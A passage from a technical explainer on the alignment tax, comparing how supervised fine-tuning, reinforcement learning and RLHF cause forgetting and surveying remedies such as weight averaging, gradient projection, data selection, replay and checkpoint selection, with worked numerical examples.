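- **Overwritten knowledge:** training changed the weights that stored a fact or skill, so no prompt can bring it back.
- **Unused knowledge:** the model can still produce the right answer but no longer does so by default.
- **A changed format:** the model gives the right answer in a form that the scoring rejects.

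The reason affects the remedy. Better scoring or a clearer prompt can fix a format problem, while overwritten knowledge calls for different training.

### Telling the causes apart

Rescoring is the easiest test to run, because it uses answers the model has already written. Kamalloo and colleagues marked answers by hand and showed how many right answers exact match can reject. Rescoring finds right answers that are worded differently from the reference answers, but not knowledge the model never expressed. A lenient marker may also favor long answers, so the comparison is fair only if the base model's answers are marked in the same way.

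Adding worked examples to the prompt can reveal losses caused by unused knowledge as well as by format. On DROP, four examples removed the SFT model's 12-point loss. Four examples can't teach a model to read, so the model already could. A score that stays low is harder to interpret, because another prompt might work. Khalil and Mourad's tuned Gemma model did no better with the base model's prompts, but over repeated attempts it sometimes gave correct answers for areas it usually got wrong, so it probably still had some of the missing facts and just produced them less often.

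The third test is to retrain the model briefly on the task and see whether the score recovers. Because retraining could teach the ability again, one precaution is to retrain on some facts and test on others. If a model is retrained on the areas of 50 places and then also recalls the areas of 50 different places, it must have known them already. Another precaution is to make the change from retraining too small to contain the skill, as in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' half-kilobyte program for school mathematics. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning recovered abilities that supervised fine-tuning had damaged. That is weaker evidence of hidden ability, since a full round of training can teach a lot.

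Comparing losses across tests can also help find the cause. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning mostly lowered scores on tests where the model writes its answer, such as code and mathematics. Scores on tests with fixed options, such as MMLU and HellaSwag, stayed fairly stable. This suggests that much of the knowledge survived, but the two groups of tests also cover different skills, which may explain some of the difference. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both forms.

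### How training on one task harms another

A language model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training on chat can change a weight that translation also needs. For a small training step, the effect on an old task is roughly:

change in old task's loss ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

Each g is a gradient, here the direction of weight change that raises that task's loss fastest, and η is the learning rate. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Training on the new task helps the old one if the gradients point in similar directions and harms it if they point in opposing directions. If they are at right angles, a small step has almost no effect on the old task.

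If a model has two weights, g_old is (1, 0), g_new is (−3, 4) and η is 0.1, training changes the weights by (0.3, −0.4). The new task's loss falls by about 2.5, and the old task's loss rises by about 0.3.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looks for this damage inside a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions. It measures how far training degraded the model's circuits, which are groups of internal components that work together on a task. The model learned the new task faster with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning disrupted more of its original circuits. The study covers one model and one task, and it doesn't prove that circuit damage caused the forgetting.

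### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under the two kinds of training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They measured the language model's forgetting with six tests unrelated to the training tasks, including MMLU and HumanEval. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with no KL penalty and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

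Researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning a new skill and keeping old ones. As the new skill improved, scores on the old tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, where the trade-off was sharpest in mathematics.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues needed many more training runs than were practical with language models. They instead used a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even and had also learned to recognise clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different sets of labels were correct. The researchers then trained the network further on digits only and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

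The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for:

| Predictor, in the small network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the starting model's answers | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the trained model's answers (as in RLHF's penalty) | 0.93 |
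| Size of the change in weights (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |
| Size of the change in internal activity (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |

In the language models, the fit with KL divergence was weaker, at 0.71. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in their estimates.

The researchers also tested whether KL divergence matters more than the training method. For the small network, they calculated the set of correct labels closest to its existing outputs. After supervised fine-tuning on those labels, the network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. In another test, training a model to imitate the answers of one trained with reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning itself.

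A small example shows why training on a model's own answers keeps it close to the starting model. Suppose a model gives two correct answers, A 40% of the time and B 10%, and is wrong the other 50%. Reinforcement learning can make it always correct by removing the wrong answers and keeping the ratio of A to B, which gives 80% A and 20% B. The KL divergence from the starting model is then log 2, or 0.69 nats. If human demonstrations all use B, a model that imitates them perfectly is also always correct, but its KL divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward reaches the always-correct model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

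Reinforcement learning also trains a model to avoid its wrong answers, which could have explained why it causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. The researchers tested this by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions. A version of reinforcement learning that used only the model's own correct answers did about as well as GRPO. A method that used wrong answers written by another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The difference in forgetting therefore depended on whether the model trained on its own answers.

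### Challenges to the explanation

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty usually made little difference. Imitating correct answers from the starting model still caused substantial forgetting, but collecting new answers from the current model before each pass through the data greatly reduced it. Developers may therefore get much of the benefit without generating new answers at every training step.

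KL divergence hasn't predicted forgetting as well in every experiment. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the link on two datasets. Models with a larger KL divergence tended to forget more on one, but often forgot less on the other, a biomedical dataset. Each correlation came from only six results, so the findings cast doubt on the link but don't refute it.

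Luo and colleagues explain how the measure could fail. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model that handles text and images on five tasks in a row, then tested it on 11 other benchmarks. Its average fell from 59.50 to 53.09 with GRPO and to 44.89 with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but it still did a lot. A KL penalty measured on the new task didn't reliably help, probably for the same reason as with InstructGPT: it misses changes on other kinds of prompt. Luo and colleagues prove a limit that uses the old task's prompts instead:

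loss in average reward ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. If B is 1, H is 100 and D is 0.0002, reward on the old task can fall by at most 0.1. If D is 0.02, the limit is 1, which is the full range of rewards, so the bound is useful only when D is tiny.

Joshi and colleagues question whether supervised fine-tuning has to cause much forgetting. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools with two sets of settings. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on the old ones. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate and found that it limited learning. But when Joshi and colleagues repeated one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, they found settings for supervised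 fine-tuning that matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

But careful settings didn't remove the difference everywhere. Joshi and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with a method that trains on the model's own answers, allowing each to lose at most 3 points on old tasks. The two did about equally well on science and tool use, but on law exam questions supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3 points and the other method gained 18.5.

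The source of the demonstrations also affects how much a model forgets. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model imitated answers from a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model lost performance on a much broader range of tasks than the Qwen model did. On GPQA Diamond, the Qwen model scored higher than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

RLHF can still cause forgetting. Most of these experiments rewarded correct answers, whereas RLHF rewards a predicted human preference. When plain PPO trained InstructGPT on its own answers, the model still scored 8 to 14 points below the SFT model on reading and translation. This may be because training on correctness changes little once a model answers correctly, while a reward model can keep giving higher scores as the policy moves further from its starting point.

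### Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* compares many remedies on one model. The researchers trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter base model, to follow instructions. They then used Anthropic's comparisons in an iterative form of best-of-n, in which the model trains on the answers that a reward model scores highest. They measured the tax relative to the instruction-tuned model.

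As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation worsened steadily, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. The size of the losses varied widely between tasks. Across the plotted models, translation scores ranged from roughly 5 to 30 BLEU and reading scores from roughly 11 to 18 F1, but common-sense accuracy stayed within about 1.5 percentage points.

The remedies included:

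- stopping training early
- penalising changes to the weights
- penalising changes to the model's outputs
- LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of all the original ones
- averaging the weights from before and after RLHF.

All of them reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. Its formula applies to every weight in the model:

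averaged weight = (1 − α) × weight before RLHF + α × weight after RLHF

An α of 0 gives the model from before RLHF, and an α of 1 gives the model from after it. If a weight was 0.50 before and 0.80 after, an α of 0.2 gives 0.56. A developer can try many values of α without further training.

An earlier version of *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* reports that averaging gave a better trade-off than raising the KL penalty in PPO. Averaging also beat replay (mixing in pretraining text, as PPO-ptx does) on translation and common sense, but not on reading. Even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data, replay covered only about 0.03% of the base model's training data, so it probably missed much of what some abilities need.

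The researchers explain the result with a simplified model of features, the clues a network uses. One network might recognise a dog by its shape and another by its fur. If their tasks are similar, an average of the two can use both clues and is less likely to fail when one is missing. Suppose each network uses n features, they share m of them, and each feature fails with probability p. For similar tasks, the average's accuracy rises with:

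√2 × (1 − p) × n / √(n + m)

If the networks share no features, this comes to √2 × (1 − p) × √n. If they share all of them, it is (1 − p) × √n, the same as for one network, so averaging doesn't help. In this model, averaging also doesn't help if the tasks have nothing in common.

The researchers treated layers differently because a network's early layers tend to represent basic things such as word meanings, which both chat and translation need, while later layers are more specialised. When they averaged only the first eight of OpenLLaMA-3B's 26 layers, both the reward and reading comprehension improved.

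The full method divides the model into three parts and gives each its own α. To limit forgetting, it keeps the mean of the three values fixed while searching for the combination with the highest reward. Using six or nine parts worked slightly less well, probably because the search overfitted the reward.

The researchers recommend a mean α of 0.2, which keeps 80% of the pre-RLHF weights. They tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models, with GPT-4 judging answers against those of a GPT-4 model:

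| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-β, averaged | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 8.10% | 9.32% | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| Reading (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense | 66.34% | 66.55% | 66.3% | 66.4% |
| Translation (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

Every score rose slightly. The larger gain in win rate amounts to about ten of AlpacaEval's 805 requests, which could be chance. Averaging seems to have recovered a little reading and translation ability without visibly reducing preference.

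### Removing the harmful part of each update

Averaging repairs a model after training, whereas Sun and colleagues change each training step to do less harm. They define the tax relative to the pretrained model, but their experiments start from instruction-tuned models.

Their method, gradient projection, first calculates gradients on small sets of general data, such as examples of helpful and truthful answers. It then removes from each safety update any movement along those directions:

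new update direction = g_safe − sum of (g_safe · u) × u

Here each u is a vector of length 1, and together they span the gradients on the general data. In the earlier example with two weights, u is (1, 0). Projection turns the gradient (−3, 4) into (0, 4), so the old task's loss no longer rises, but the new task's loss falls by 1.6 per step instead of 2.5. Projection removes movement in both directions along each u, including movement that would have helped the general task.

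The protection is approximate. It applies to small steps and only to the abilities that the general data represents. The directions also change as the model trains, so Sun and colleagues recalculated them every 5 steps for DPO and every 30 for SFT.

They used 10,000 safety examples to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with SFT and then DPO. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, SimpleQA tests short factual questions, and higher is better throughout:

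| Remedy | StrongReject | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.83 | 3.33 | 73.50 | 64.33 |
| None | 95.53 | 0.53 | 72.14 | 51.94 |
| Averaging weights | 73.44 | 1.62 | 72.93 | 60.44 |
| Mixing in general data | 73.16 | 3.49 | 70.86 | 56.93 |
| LoRA | 100.00 | 0.00 | 64.79 | 29.39 |
| Gradient projection | 97.14 | 3.03 | 70.64 | 63.96 |

Projection kept almost all of the model's instruction-following with no loss on StrongReject, but the MMLU score was slightly lower than without a remedy. With a Llama model, projection recovered only part of the loss. The IFEval score fell from 67.28 to 43.25 without a remedy and to 57.67 with projection.

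Sun and colleagues also report that the overall gain for the Qwen model rose from 33.98% to 42.74%. This figure is the mean of the relative changes on ten tests, so tests with low scores affect it heavily. SimpleQA's rise from 0.53 to 3.03 accounts for about 7.5 points of the 8.8-point increase. The individual scores are a better guide, and the gain on IFEval is the most convincing.

SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes with ordinary training, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in. The choice of general data also matters. In DPO runs, a single direction based on truthful answers helped on SimpleQA, while one based on helpful answers did little, so a developer has to know which abilities to protect.

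### Choosing comparisons that cause less forgetting

Kim and colleagues leave the training method alone and choose which comparisons to use. Their tax is the drop from the reference model's average score, here on five general tests. For each comparison, they calculate three warning signs:

- **A large gap in probability.** The reference model finds one answer much more likely, per token, than the other. If it already favours the preferred answer, there is little to learn. If it strongly favours the rejected one, training has to change a lot.
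- **A large gap in length.** DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer. Suppose training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01. If the preferred answer is 200 tokens longer, its total rises by 2 more than the other's, and DPO counts this as progress although the model has learned nothing about quality.
- **Similar vocabulary to general tasks.** Kim and colleagues expected such comparisons to interfere with general abilities.

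To test each sign, the researchers sorted Anthropic's comparisons into five equal groups by that sign and trained a Llama model on each group. The performance loss rose from 0.08 points in the group with the smallest probability gaps to 3.48 in the group with the largest. When they sorted by length, it rose from 0.38 to 2.19. Similar vocabulary didn't increase forgetting, but it reduced how much the model learned about people's preferences.

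The final method adds the three signs together and keeps the 5% of comparisons with the lowest total. The table shows the results in points, where "gain" is the improvement in predicting people's choices:

| Model and data | Tax: all data | Tax: random 5% | Tax: selected 5% | Gain: all data | Gain: random 5% | Gain: selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 | 2.09 | 0.86 | 3.76 | 3.16 | 4.61 |
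| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 8.67 | 7.00 | 10.82 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 3.33 | 1.92 | 3.39 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 8.06 | 3.46 | 8.37 |

Using less data alone achieved 58–97% of the reduction in the alignment tax. Selecting the data carefully reduced the tax further, but it helped more by keeping the gain that a random sample partly lost.

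The gain here is in how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. It isn't a win rate, because nobody compared the answers the model writes. Tang and colleagues found that the policies with the best answers could be the worst at this kind of prediction, so the selected data still needs to be tested with human raters.

### Mixing in other tasks

Another approach is to keep training the language model on other tasks. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show why this helps when training consists of imitating examples. A language model that imitates its data perfectly loses the old behaviour entirely if the data shows only new behaviour, but keeps the old behaviour 10% of the time if 10% of the data shows that behaviour.

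In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), combining replay with a KL penalty reduced forgetting more than sevenfold on average, and the model learned the new material as well as it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

During reinforcement learning, developers can include tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The reward for these tasks doesn't depend on a rater's taste, so a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such training does little damage to other abilities. When they used reinforcement learning to train models to follow precise instructions, answer general knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, scores on the other tasks didn't noticeably fall.

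However, they trained on one task at a time and didn't combine it with human preferences. Olmo 3 is closer to how models are trained in practice. Adding mathematics, code and conversation to its training on precise instructions prevented a loss in chat quality. But the final stage of Olmo's training, which used such a mixture, lowered the smaller model's recall of obscure facts. Developers therefore can't assume that training on checkable tasks protects skills beyond the ones those tasks exercise.

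### Choosing a checkpoint

A training run produces many checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, and the one with the highest win rate may have lost the most on other abilities. Joshi and colleagues suggest choosing either the model with the largest gain on the new task minus loss on the old ones, or the model with the largest gain among those whose loss stays within a set limit. In their science experiment, choosing by the new task alone gained 2.2 more points on that task but lost 7.1 more on old abilities. Testing every old ability takes substantial resources, but three of their nine categories (MMLU, MATH and a safety test) led to the same choices as all nine.

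Suppose a developer has three checkpoints from an RLHF run. **All the numbers in this example are invented.** The win rate is against the starting model, which scores 50% by definition:

| Checkpoint | Win rate | Benchmark average | Gain | Loss | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 70.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 60% | 69.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| B | 68% | 68.5 | 18 | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| C | 71% | 63.0 | 21 | 7.0 | 14.0 |

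On a plot with win rate along the bottom and benchmark score up the side, the line is nearly flat from the start to B and then falls steeply to C. None of the checkpoints is better than another on both measures, so the choice depends on what the developer values:

- By win rate alone, C is best.
- By gain minus loss, B is best.
- With a limit of 2 points on the loss, B is best. With a limit of 1 point, it is A.

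People differ in how much they value a benchmark point relative to a point of win rate. Moving from A to B gains 8 points of win rate and loses 1 benchmark point, so A is better than B only if a benchmark point is worth more than 8 points of win rate. Moving from B to C gains 3 points of win rate and loses 5.5 benchmark points, so C is better than B only if a benchmark point is worth less than 3/5.5, or about 0.55, of a point of win rate. B is the best choice if a benchmark point is worth between 0.55 and 8 points of win rate.

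C's lead over B could be due to chance, because with 1,000 comparisons for each checkpoint, each win rate has a margin of error of about 3 points. The developer should check this, preferably by asking people to compare B and C directly. A benchmark average can also hide a large loss on one task, which matters if customers depend on that task.

Finally, knowing why C lost 7 points can change how it compares with A and B. Suppose rescoring shows that 4.5 of those points came from correct answers that were marked wrong because they were in a new format, and that A and B have no such problem. C's real loss is then 2.5 points and its gain minus loss is 18.5, which makes it the best by that rule. A developer who accepts a loss of at most 2 points would still choose B.
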